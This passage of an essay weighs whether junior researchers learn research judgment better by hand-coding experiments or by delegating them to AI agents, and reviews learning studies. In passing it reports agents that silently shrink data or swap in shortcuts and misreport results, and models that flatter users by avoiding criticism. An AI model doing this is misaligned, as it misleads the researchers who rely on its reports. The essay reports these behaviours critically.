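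Researchers also learn less from extra results that resemble one another. Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher who urges doctoral students to master agents, cites a *Nature* study of 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics studied. The study covers all kinds of AI, and ambitious scientists may adopt new tools sooner. Still, juniors need varied examples to build taste, and those who let an agent propose the next experiment may well end up with many variations on one idea.

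### Can a junior trust the results?

The most serious objection is that silent bugs corrupt the feedback that is supposed to teach taste. The damage depends on whether the errors are random or biased toward one result. Suppose ideas of a certain kind work about half the time, and bugs reverse a share *e* of the results at random. Then *n* results carry roughly as much information as *n*(1 − 2*e*)² correct ones. If one result in ten is reversed, 100 results carry about as much information as 64 correct ones, so a junior researcher who runs three times as many experiments still learns more than one whose handwritten code has no bugs.

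Running more experiments doesn't cancel out errors that always go in the same direction. If an agent reuses an evaluation script that adds three points to every new method's score, the junior will see the false gain in all 100 experiments and be more confident in it than after three experiments. Faster iteration therefore worsens the problem that Hogarth's physician had.

To guard against wrong code, BlueDot tells participants to have the model that wrote the code summarize it, and to "keep asking it questions until you are confident it is doing it right". This is better than not checking. A junior researcher who asks which word the probe reads, and learns that it reads the first, has found a serious mistake without reading any code. Asking that question also requires some thought about the experiment, since the first word of a statement isn't enough to determine whether the rest is true.

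But the method finds only the errors the junior thinks to ask about, and beginners don't know what to ask. If the model misunderstood the request when it wrote the code, it may well repeat the misunderstanding when it explains it. In Schwartz's project, even models from different companies sometimes missed the same error. Suppose one round of questions finds half the errors. An equally effective second check that fails for unrelated reasons would find half of the rest, for a total of 75%. A second round with the same model might find none and still make the junior more confident.

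Feeling confident is also a bad signal for when to stop, because a fluent explanation is reassuring whether or not it is correct. Nanda told Wiblin that language models tend to avoid criticizing the user, and that he gets franker answers by pretending that somebody else did the work. Juniors could likewise present their code as somebody else's, preferably in a new conversation so that the model doesn't start from its earlier account of what the program does.

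Monperrus has a better rule, which is to audit what the program did. He cites a 2026 study by Yu and colleagues, which found that agents silently shrink data sets or substitute shortcuts for failed components, so the program runs and the numbers look plausible but the experiment doesn't test the claim. A model's summary may leave this out. If the junior asked for 10,000 statements, the program can print how many it used, along with ten of them as the model received them. The junior can just as easily request a run with shuffled labels. They don't need to write code for any of this, but they do need to know what the output should look like. In the imagined sprint, two hours of such checks would leave time for about eight experiments instead of nine.

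## Where do the two views predict different results?

The claim that writing code builds research taste can mean that nobody acquires taste without implementing their own experiments, that anyone who implements enough of them acquires it, or that implementation is the best use of a junior researcher's time. Evidence against one of these claims may not refute the others.

### Necessary, sufficient or just the best use of an hour

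In *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us*, Karamanis comes close to claiming that implementation is necessary. He writes that every shortcut leaves a student diminished, which presumably means worse than the same student would otherwise have been. A single success story can't refute that, because nobody can see how that student would have turned out after a year of debugging. Refuting it takes two comparable groups, one of which delegates and does just as well. If he instead means that nobody can judge experiments well without having coded them, a few clear exceptions would refute him. They would be juniors who have delegated since their first day and who, without AI, catch wrong results as reliably as experienced researchers do.

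The claim that implementation is sufficient would be false if people who had coded for years still trusted results they should have doubted. The gzip researchers, for example, wrote their own classifier and accepted how it scored ties. Hardly anyone defends the claim outright, and even Alice meets her supervisor every week. But a mentor relies on this claim when they tell a junior to write everything by hand and expect taste to follow.

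The claim that coding is the best use of an hour compares it with the alternatives. Even if coding teaches a great deal, the claim would be refuted if juniors who delegated for the same number of hours ended up with better judgment. The claim can also be true of one period of training and false of another, so BlueDot and Karamanis could both be right. BlueDot argues only about a 30-hour sprint, and tells participants to decide which skill they want and train only that one. Karamanis is thinking of a student's first year and its effects five years later.

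Mentors mostly need an answer to this last question, since few of them will ban agents or ban handwritten code altogether.

### The break-even point

A simple formula shows what the comparison depends on. Let *N* be the number of experimental cycles a junior completes, and let *ℓ* be the average amount the junior learns from one cycle. Total learning is then

*L* = *N* × *ℓ*

With the subscript *h* for work by hand and *a* for work with an agent, delegation teaches more if

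*N*ₐ × *ℓ*ₐ > *N*ₕ × *ℓ*ₕ

Dividing both sides by *N*ₕ × *ℓ*ₐ gives

*N*ₐ / *N*ₕ > *ℓ*ₕ / *ℓ*ₐ

So delegation wins only if it multiplies the number of cycles by more than it divides the learning per cycle.

Suppose a junior has 30 hours and can complete 5 cycles by hand or 15 with an agent (these numbers are invented). The two methods tie if the junior learns a third as much from a delegated cycle as from a handwritten one. If the junior learns half as much, the 15 delegated cycles equal 7.5 handwritten ones, so the junior learns more by delegating. If the junior learns a fifth as much, they equal only 3, fewer than the 5 completed by hand.

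Now suppose that a fifth of the delegated results are silently wrong and teach nothing. Only 12 of the 15 cycles count, and the methods tie when

12 × *ℓ*ₐ = 5 × *ℓ*ₕ, or *ℓ*ₐ / *ℓ*ₕ = 5/12 ≈ 42%

A junior who learned a third as much from each delegated cycle as from each handwritten one would have tied before but now loses, 4 to 5. This generously assumes that the handwritten experiments contain no silent bugs. If one of the five is also wrong, the comparison is 12 to 4 and the break-even point returns to a third, because it moves only when the two error rates differ.

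A wrong result can also do worse than teach nothing, because a junior who believes it learns something false. If bugs reverse a random fifth of the results, 15 results are worth about 15 × (1 − 2 × 0.2)² = 5.4 correct ones by the earlier formula for such errors. Each delegated cycle would then have to teach 93% as much as an error-free handwritten one, and faster iteration would lose almost all of its advantage.

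### Is a fifth realistic?

Nobody has measured how often the experiments that juniors delegate contain unnoticed errors, but some recent figures suggest that a rate of one in five isn't absurd. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked numbers in papers that nine AI agents had written about open research problems. Annotators could not trace roughly 23% of the numerical claims in one sample, and 31% in another, to the right result. About four in five of these numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to something else. For example, a paper might give a single run's score as the average over three runs, or a standard deviation as a mean.

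These are reporting errors, so the underlying experiment may have been sound, and a junior who opened the result files might never be misled. An AI judge found mismatches between the paper and the code in none of its checks of one agent, but in 56% to 84% of its checks of six others. The right number for the formula therefore depends heavily on which agent the junior uses, and it will probably fall.

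Some errors lie in the experiment itself. Monperrus warns about silent shortcuts, and *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that tested a method at a scale too small for its advantage to appear and concluded that it didn't work. A junior researcher who accepts that conclusion drops a good idea and wrongly believes the experiment showed that it fails.

Passing tests are weak evidence that code is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents keep adding features to software, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed hidden tests. This was ordinary software, which is usually easier to test than a machine learning experiment, though the hidden tests may have been demanding.

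### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for how well people choose their experiments. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on how people and AI systems gather new knowledge, treats this as a separate factor alongside the number of experiments and the insight gained from each. Delegation could make these choices worse, since a junior who has to spend six hours on every experiment has a good reason to think before starting one. It could also improve them, since a junior who can run fifteen experiments can try a few long shots.

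Learning per cycle can also vary among people who delegate. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes the kind of AI help people receive from how much of the thinking they do themselves. People can read hints passively or check a full answer line by line. A junior who predicts each result before seeing it might be far above the break-even point while a colleague with the same agent is far below it, so an average over the two would not describe either person.

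The formula also adds together kinds of learning that may need to be kept separate. Fifteen quick cycles could improve a junior's forecasts without improving their choice of problems. Some of what people learn also goes out of date faster than the rest. *You can't skip exploration* describes taste as capital that loses value as a field changes, which happens quickly in AI. Familiarity with one library's quirks may be useless in two years, but the habit of shuffling labels will probably still be useful.

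Finally, the fifteen cycles take money as well as time. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of model output per day at list prices (OpenAI, 2026). A junior researcher who pays for their own model use may not be able to afford all fifteen.

An experiment with schoolchildren came close to measuring both parts of the formula. Klahr, Triona and Williams (2007), in *Hands on What?*, asked seventh and eighth graders to design a mousetrap-powered car that would travel as far as possible. Some built real cars and others built virtual ones on a screen. Within each group, some could build a fixed number of cars and others had a fixed amount of time. With the number fixed, a difference between real and virtual cars would show how much students learn per cycle from handling the car. With the time fixed, it would show the combined effect of handling and speed. All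 four groups improved about equally, both in understanding what makes a car go far and in designing one.

This fits poorly with the implementation view, because handling the parts produced no detectable gain in learning. But it gives the iteration view little support either. If the children built cars faster on a screen, as one would expect, the extra cars didn't help them learn more. The comparison with coding agents is also loose, because the children at the screen still chose every part themselves, whereas an agent may make the decisions as well as write the code. Triona and Klahr (2003), in *Point and Click or Grab and Heft*, had already complained that "active manipulation" was poorly defined, and "writing the code oneself" has much the same problem.

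### What each view predicts

The table shows what each view predicts if two groups of juniors train for the same number of hours, one writing and debugging its own code and the other delegating that work. Both groups take the first five tests without AI. Outcome forecasting means predicting an experiment's result before it is known, then scoring the prediction against the actual result.

| Test | Implementation view | Iteration view | Can it decide? |
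|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Hand-coders do better | Hand-coders do better, but debugging isn't taste | No, both agree |
| Spotting a wrong result | Hand-coders do better, because their own bugs have misled them | Delegators do better, because they have seen more normal results | Yes |
| Outcome forecasting | Hand-coders do at least as well, despite seeing fewer results | Delegators do better | Yes |
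| Experiment design | Hand-coders do better, because they know the hidden choices and costs | Delegators do better, because they have seen more designs fail | Yes |
| Problem choice a year later | Hand-coders do better | Delegators do better, perhaps slightly | In principle, but slowly |
| Performance with AI available | Delegators do about as well on routine work | Delegators do as well or better | No, both largely agree |

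The two rows where the views agree are unfortunately among the easiest to measure. If hand-coders are much better at debugging, a supporter of the iteration view can reply that people get better at what they practice and that agents now do the debugging. If delegators produce good work with an agent, Karamanis can reply that he already said Bob's paper was as good as Alice's. He would expect Bob to fall behind only when the agent made a mistake that somebody had to notice, and the table covers spotting wrong results in a separate row.

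Ranking people by their performance with AI may even put them in the wrong order. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game with AI help and then without it. Those who did better with help tended to do worse alone, with a correlation of −0.31 among 97 players. A company that promoted juniors based on their assisted work could be choosing the wrong ones.

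Spotting a wrong result is probably the most important row, because silent bugs are supposed to teach suspicion. It is also hard to test. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an agent-written paper and gave reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers who had only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. Another four, who could also question AI agents with access to the full research record, found an average of 3.50. The groups were tiny, but the figures suggest that hand-coders and delegators will both score near zero if the errors are this hard to find. They also suggest that if the juniors can use an auditing agent, the score will mostly reflect the agent. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews a number of existing trials and concludes that none can replace a delayed test of whether people can verify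 results.

Outcome forecasting favors the iteration view most, because the delegators have seen three times as many outcomes. If the two groups tied on this test, the hand-coders would have learned as much from 5 cycles as the delegators had from 15, so delegating would have saved no time.

Karamanis cares most about problem choice, and predicts that in five years Alice will be choosing her own problems and supervising her own students. But a junior chooses perhaps one or two problems a year, and luck affects how each choice turns out, so even a large study might not detect a real difference in how well juniors choose problems.

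The results could also be mixed. *You can't skip exploration* compares proposing good experiments to a chef's work and judging proposals to a food critic's. Hand-coders might become better at judging proposals, and delegators better at making them. This would not settle which view is right, and mentors would have to decide which skill they needed more.

### What else could explain good taste?

Both views assume that people learn taste from something about the experiments, but mentors might matter much more. Many experienced researchers wrote a lot of code while someone more experienced criticized their work every week, and their taste may come mostly from that criticism. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) builds an economic model on this idea. A novice works alongside an expert, absorbs the expert's tacit knowledge and starts the next period at the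 expert's level of skill. The model assumes this transfer and isn't evidence for it. If mentoring does matter most, juniors with the same amount of good feedback should end up with similar taste, whether or not they wrote the code and whether they ran 5 experiments or 15. Karamanis's story contradicts this prediction, since Alice and Bob turn out differently despite having the same supervisor and the same weekly meetings, but the story is fictional and so isn't evidence either.

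Ability is a simpler explanation. People who are good at abstract reasoning may find it easy both to write code and to judge experiments, in which case the best judges in a laboratory will usually be good programmers even if neither skill taught them the other. The same goes for heavy users of agents, who may have been unusually curious to begin with. To rule this out, researchers have to assign juniors to a method at random, and it helps to compare how much each person improves. In Fan's notation the gain is

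Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

where *K*₀ is what a person can do without AI before the training and *K*₁ what they can do without it afterwards.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) made this separation in an experiment with logic puzzles. People solved puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI system for help, and a statistical model estimated each person's initial ability and how much it changed. Those who put more independent effort into the puzzles improved more. But the researchers varied only how much it cost to ask for help. People decided for themselves how hard to think, so motivation could explain both the effort and the improvement.

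Taste might also come mainly from reading papers and arguing about them. A junior can read about dozens of experiments in the 30 hours it takes to run 5 or 15. *You can't skip exploration* holds that people usually learn more by trying research than by reading or talking about it, because a description carries much less information than the experience. The essay offers no data, and the worked-example effect suggests that beginners, at least, can learn a lot from other people's solutions. A third group of juniors could spend their 30 hours guessing the results of published experiments, looking them up and discussing the surprises. If they did as well as the other two groups, we couldn't conclude that either writing code or running more experiments is what builds taste.

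## What have experiments on AI-assisted learners found?

Nobody seems to have trained one group of junior researchers to write their own experiment code and another to delegate it, and then compared their taste. The closest evidence comes from trials in which people learned programming, mathematics, chess or the basics of gene editing, with or without AI, and were then tested without AI help. None of them were learning to do research, but the same question applies of what people still learn when AI does part of the work.

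### Two tasks with an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report the trial that bears most directly on the dispute about code. They recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for doing several things at once. Each participant had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run and then a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone received instructions with examples and could search the web. A random half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write a complete solution to either task on request.

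Both groups then took a 14-question quiz without AI. They had to find errors in code, work out what code does and explain the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin left out code-writing questions so that forgotten syntax wouldn't affect the scores.

The hand-coders averaged 67% and the AI group 50%, according to Anthropic, which supported the trial through a fellowship program. The difference is 0.738 standard deviations, with *p* = 0.010, so a gap at least this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred trials if AI made no difference. If scores follow a bell curve, the average hand-coder did better than about 77% of the AI group. With only 26 people in each group, the estimate is imprecise, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, which doesn't quite match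 the 17-point difference between the averages Anthropic reported.

The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the hand-coders about 25, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.391). Some people in the AI group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. However, everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four hand-coders ran out of time.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the hand-coders had met more errors. The median hand-coder ran into three, compared with one for the median AI user. Many errors were typos, but some concerned the central ideas of Trio. Some Trio functions can pause while they wait for something, and the programmer has to mark each call to one with "await". Anyone who forgets gets a warning that the function was never awaited, and has to find out what that means before going on. The size-mismatch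 error in the probe project similarly reveals a belief the junior didn't know they held.

This explanation is plausible, but the trial doesn't establish it. Shen and Tamkin randomized access to AI, not the number of errors, and they hadn't planned to compare question types. The errors they counted also produced error messages, and practice at fixing those may not make anyone suspicious of a program that runs to the end and gives a plausible answer.

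In the AI group, nine people pasted the assistant's code and nine retyped it, which took them about as long as the hand-coders needed. Those who retyped the code scored no better on the quiz than those who pasted it, so typing alone doesn't seem to teach much. This is evidence against the simplest version of the implementation view. Karpathy's advice against copying and pasting may still be sound, because he wants learners to write their own version.

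### Six ways of using the same assistant

Scores varied widely within the AI group. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative AI debugging | Asked the assistant again and again to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
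| AI delegation | Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation-then-comprehension | Had the assistant write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 33%, while the twelve in the last three averaged 69%, slightly more than the hand-coders. If the patterns caused these scores, half of the AI group lost nothing by using the assistant. Supporters of the iteration view could cite the last row in particular, where people let the assistant write the code and then studied it, much as Beck's juniors do, but that row contains only two people.

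Participants also chose how they used AI. Someone who already had a rough idea of how Trio works could ask good questions about concepts, while someone who was lost would be more likely to paste one error after another into the chat. Poor understanding may therefore have caused the repeated AI debugging rather than resulted from it. Fan reviewed this literature and found no study that randomly assigned people to different ways of using AI.

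The patterns also fit the scores suspiciously well. The 17-point gap equals 0.738 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 23 points. With that spread, splitting the AI users into a higher-scoring half and a lower-scoring half would put the two averages about 37 points apart. Grouping them by pattern produces a gap just as large. Habits of asking questions are unlikely to separate high scorers from low scorers as well as sorting by score does, so some of the fit is probably luck or hindsight.

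Research on self-explanation also suggests that engagement matters. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* cites a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which prompting learners to explain their reasoning moderately improved learning. In the Trio trial, however, the assistant produced the explanations, and learners' own explanations sometimes work better than ones they receive.

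### Pilots and participants

The first two of Shen and Tamkin's four pilots failed because participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the first pilot, which had 39 participants, 35% of that group used AI. In the second, which had 107 participants and stricter warnings, about 25% still did, for both the coding and the quiz. They then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

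Cheating of this kind can hide a real effect. Suppose the true gap is 17 points, but 35% of the people assigned to code by hand learn only as much as the AI group. The measured gap then shrinks to 0.65 × 17, or about 11 points, which a trial with 52 people could easily fail to detect. Cheating would be even harder to prevent in a comparison that ran for months with juniors who use agents every day.

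The last pilot, with 20 participants, produced a much larger effect than the main trial. Only 60% of the hand-coders finished both tasks, compared with 90% of the AI group, and recordings showed several of them struggling with ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Yet the hand-coders scored 1.7 standard deviations higher on the quiz. For the main trial, Shen and Tamkin added hints about the syntax, and the gap fell to 0.738 standard deviations. With only 20 participants in the pilot, the estimate of 1.7 is too uncertain to show that struggling with syntax was useful.

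Anthropic describes the 52 participants as "mostly junior". They were new to Trio, but 29 had been coding for seven years or more and only four for three years or less. The hand-coders did better on average at every level of experience, so the finding may well apply to juniors, but a group of four is weak evidence.

The participants also had no strong reason to learn the library. They knew a quiz would follow, but they received a flat $150 and were told to work as fast as possible. They took the quiz immediately afterwards, so the study didn't measure what they remembered a month later. They also used a chat assistant, not a coding agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm, because writing a question to a chat assistant at least forces people to think about the task. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication yet.

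### Learning per task and learning per hour

The first three pilots had five tasks. Shen and Tamkin then reduced these to two, partly because people with AI would otherwise have completed more tasks and met more of the library's concepts. That made sense for their purpose, but according to the iteration view, the benefit of AI comes from those extra tasks. In the formula *L* = *N* × *ℓ*, where *L* is total learning, *N* is the number of cycles and *ℓ* is the learning from each, the trial kept *N* the same for almost everyone and measured only *ℓ*.

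As a rough calculation, if quiz scores measured learning directly, the AI group would have needed to work 67/50, or 1.34, times as fast as the hand-coders to learn as much per hour. They worked only about 1.09 times as fast, so the hand-coders learned more per hour even by this standard, which is generous to the AI group.

In another trial, the AI group saved much more time. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared students who did coding tasks with and without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT scored 89% on the tasks and took 16.4 minutes on average, while those without it scored 69% and took 24.1 minutes. Immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group recalled less, 41% against 53%. That gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, roughly the same as in the Trio trial.

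Judged by raw scores of 41% with ChatGPT and 53% without, the ChatGPT group had to be 53/41, or 1.29, times as fast to learn as much in the same time. They were 1.47 times as fast, so they would learn more, provided they spent the time they saved on more tasks and learned equally well from those. But students can get some answers right by guessing or from what they already know. If that accounts for 25 percentage points of each score, the ChatGPT group learned 16 points' worth and the others 28. The ChatGPT group would then need to be 28/16, or 1.75, times as fast, so the students who coded by hand would learn more in the same time.

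The same data can support either side, depending on what the students would have scored before they started. Comparing final scores is enough to show that AI users know less after a task, but to compare learning per hour, researchers also have to test people beforehand.

### Handing the code to an agent

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an early coding agent, which ran on GPT-4.1, with 54 computer science students who built a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. The researchers randomly gave each student either the agent, which edited their files directly, or a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic snippets. Students with the chatbot had to write or adapt the code themselves. The study had no group without AI because the researchers doubted they could keep students from using it.

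The agent users finished faster and produced more accurate code. All the students then answered twelve questions about their own programs, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. Some questions were about which functions the program contained, and others were about what a piece of code was for. The agent users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower (*p* < 0.002).

The only questions on which the agent users weren't clearly worse asked what would happen if someone changed the code, for instance by making a loop skip the last row of the board. These questions come closest to outcome forecasting, because the student has to predict the result of a change they haven't tried. Each student answered only three of them, so the lack of a clear difference is weak evidence. Still, the agent users' deficit was clearer in their memory of the code than in their predictions of its behavior.

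The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their game, and everyone had to use the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues argue that the agent users' better starting code was offset by their weaker understanding of it. A junior researcher who inherits an agent's probe code and wants to run a follow-up experiment by hand would be in a similar position.

Agents also hid differences in ability that a supervisor could otherwise have seen in the finished programs. Students who knew more about web programming at the start produced better games with the chatbot. With the agent, nearly everyone's first version was good, but the students who had known less understood less of what they submitted.

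Reviewing the agent's edits carefully may have helped a little. Seven students who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for six who accepted changes automatically. But the careful reviewers also knew more beforehand, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average. Most juniors who delegate are unlikely to review more closely than that, especially if they have ten experiments to get through. Many students realized they understood their code poorly but liked the agent anyway.

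The trial by Balepur and colleagues matches current practice better than the Trio study does, but it measured only whether people understood the program they had just made, not whether they had learned a skill they could use elsewhere. A junior researcher may forget the function names in last week's experiment and still have learned something from its result.

### Answers, hints and a tempting button

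Trials outside programming suggest that the kind of help matters. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest, in which about a thousand high-school students in Turkey practiced mathematics without AI, with a plain GPT-4 tutor, or with a tutor that gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions. Fan reports that the plain tutor raised performance on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later unassisted exam by 17%.

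This 17% is a share of the control group's score, so it isn't comparable with the 17 percentage points in the Trio trial. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, give the loss as 0.19 standard deviations, about a quarter of the effect that Shen and Tamkin found.

The students with hints did 127% better in practice than those without AI, but the two groups' exam scores were statistically indistinguishable. The hints apparently prevented most or all of the harm. But since doing better in practice didn't detectably raise exam scores, the number of successful experiments a junior researcher runs may be a poor measure of their progress.

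*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports similar effects from trials with 1,222 participants in total. AI improved people's immediate results but lowered their later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. It also made people less persistent, which could matter for research because Nanda counts the confidence to carry on after failures as part of taste.

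Consultants without technical training have used AI to do data science. According to Shen and Tamkin, Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton because the consultants lost their added technical abilities without it. This counts against the idea that people pick up technical skills just by producing technical work with AI. It isn't evidence of harm, since the consultants lacked those abilities to begin with.

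Withholding answers can also go too far. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which AI feedback either told them what to change or only prompted them to reflect. The odds that students revised their work were about three times as high with direct feedback, and a mixture of the two worked better still. Beginners who received only questions often didn't know what to do with them, as Bjork would expect of learners who lack the knowledge needed to handle a difficulty. However, this result concerns whether students revised their work, not how much they learned.

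In another long experiment, Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani had more than 200 chess club members train for 12 weeks on an app that came in two versions (*AI-Enabled Chess Training*). Both versions alerted players when an especially good move was available, without revealing it, and explained the move afterwards if they had missed it. In one version, players could also press a button at any time to see the best move.

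Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that players without that button improved by 64% and players with it by 30%, and that the gap was still there weeks after the training ended. People used the button sparingly at first, but by the end they were pressing it every three or four moves. In interviews they said they knew it was bad for their learning. Strong players overused it too, and those who played for enjoyment resisted only somewhat better.

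The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the alerts were better than ordinary training. But the players with the button completed fewer training games than the others, which contradicts a common assumption behind the iteration view, that learners will use the time AI saves them to practice more. These players also got worse over the weeks at deciding when to struggle and when to ask for help, which casts doubt on the idea that juniors can be left to make that decision when they work with an agent.

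### Trials in which AI users learned more

AI doesn't always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about blockchain technology, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. About half could use any AI tool. On a test without AI, those students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the rest, or 0.27 standard deviations. That is a large effect for education, where the median effect across 747 randomized trials is 0.10 standard deviations. When the students returned about a week later, the gap was still 5.1 points.

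Contractor and Reyes also tested the students beforehand. Those without AI went from about 31% to 56% correct, a gain of 26 points, so with its extra 6.7 points, the AI group learned about a quarter more in the same session. The two groups spent about the same time overall, but the students with AI spent 12% less of it on writing and 10% more on reading and searching for information.

This is probably the best experimental support for the iteration view. AI took over some of the work of producing text, and the students spent more time on the subject and learned more about it. A junior who leaves the coding to an agent and spends the time on results might benefit in the same way. The analogy is imperfect, though, because writing code exposes misunderstandings more often than writing an essay does. The students who wrote without AI gave up reading time for an activity that rarely showed them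 when they had misunderstood carbon capture.

How the students used AI mattered here as well. About half of the AI users mainly had it explain things, and their advantage on the test lasted. About a third mainly had it write for them, and any improvement in their essays disappeared when they had to write without it. Again, the students chose how to use AI themselves. Stronger students also tended to gain more from AI, which would weaken the hope that agents will help weaker juniors catch up.

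A Brazilian trial found the opposite after a longer delay. In *ChatGPT as Cognitive Crutch*, 120 university students studied AI and machine learning concepts with or without ChatGPT and took a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used ChatGPT averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the others 6.85, according to ScienceAlert's *Study Finds ChatGPT May Help You Learn Faster But There's a Catch*. The students in the two trials may have used AI differently, since ordinary forgetting would have brought the two groups' scores closer together rather than put the ChatGPT users 11 percentage points behind.

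Incentives could be one reason. Contractor and Reyes gave students a lottery ticket for every correct answer, which encouraged them to learn while they worked. In the Trio trial, pay didn't depend on quiz scores. Balepur and colleagues didn't tell their students there would be questions. People who mainly want to finish a task will tend to let AI do it. But incentives can't explain everything, because the chess players pressed the button even though they wanted to improve.

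AI has also helped learners when used as a teacher. Contractor and Reyes cite trials in which teacher-guided practice with a chatbot raised test scores by 0.21 to 0.26 standard deviations, and one in which an AI tutor based on the course textbook raised exam results by 0.34. Results for beginning programmers have been mixed. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026) tested AI-generated walkthroughs of what a program does as it runs. The walkthroughs improved immediate performance at a university in Delft, mainly on one topic, but made no overall difference at a university in Toronto.

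The largest gain in Fan's review comes from a trial in which 968 participants practiced responding to other people with empathy while an AI system judged their attempts and guided them. The AI did none of the work for them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. Empathy is very different from machine learning, but like research taste it is a kind of judgment that people find hard to put into words. A junior could use AI similarly by proposing an experiment and having a model criticize it before anyone writes code. Today's models may not be good enough critics of research for this, though. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, for example, mixed serious flaws with trivial ones.

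Contractor and Reyes calculate an average benefit of 0.18 standard deviations across their own trial and 13 others. The trials tested such different kinds of help that this average doesn't predict what will happen to any particular learner, and it may be too high. Fan cites a meta-analysis of AI in mathematics education that found signs of substantial publication bias, and a review of 56 studies, only 21% of which had enough participants to meet a minimum standard of statistical power.

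### From library quizzes to research taste

None of these trials asked anyone to choose an experiment or interpret its result. The Trio quiz tested something closer to what Nanda calls the conceptual framework, the explicit knowledge a researcher can reason from. If delegation leaves juniors with less of this knowledge, their taste could suffer too. But only some of what a junior learns by coding a probe belongs to that framework, such as how a language model represents a sentence. The function names in a particular library hardly belong to it, and the trials with programmers mostly tested people on the library or program they were working with.

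Both views predict the large gap on debugging questions, so the gap doesn't favor either. The iteration view's claim that juniors who delegate will judge experiments better after a year is compatible with all the Trio trial's results. To contradict that claim, a trial would have to let the AI group run more experiments and then test both groups' judgment.

The essays in Contractor and Reyes's trial come a little closer to measuring judgment. Graders with a master's degree or a doctorate scored them on several qualities, including the use of evidence. A week after the first session, everyone wrote without AI, and the students who had previously used it did better on style and relevance to the question. Contractor and Reyes don't mention a similar gain in the use of evidence, the quality that matters most when a researcher has to decide what messy results support.

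Chess training may be the closest comparison, because players make a series of decisions and soon learn how good each one was. But choosing the move is the whole task in chess, so a player who presses the button gives up all of the judgment. A junior who delegates only the code still decides which statements to use, where to read the activations and what to compare the score with. The chess result is therefore a stronger argument against asking an agent which experiment to run next than against letting it write the code.

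With coding agents, the two are hard to separate, because an agent also decides whatever the junior leaves open, such as which layer or baseline to use. The junior may not notice when this happens, whereas the chess players knew when they were pressing the button.

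## What happened in other skilled work when machines took over the hands-on part?

Trials of AI-assisted learners rarely last more than a few months, but doctors, Go players, schoolchildren and programmers have used machines for part of their work for years. Some seem to have lost skill, while others clearly gained it.

### Doctors who look for polyps with an AI detector

In a colonoscopy, a doctor withdraws a camera through the large intestine and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI detector analyzes the same video and draws a box around anything suspicious. Doctors judge their performance partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

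Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that installed an AI detector in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not on others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the detector arrived and the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed about the same.

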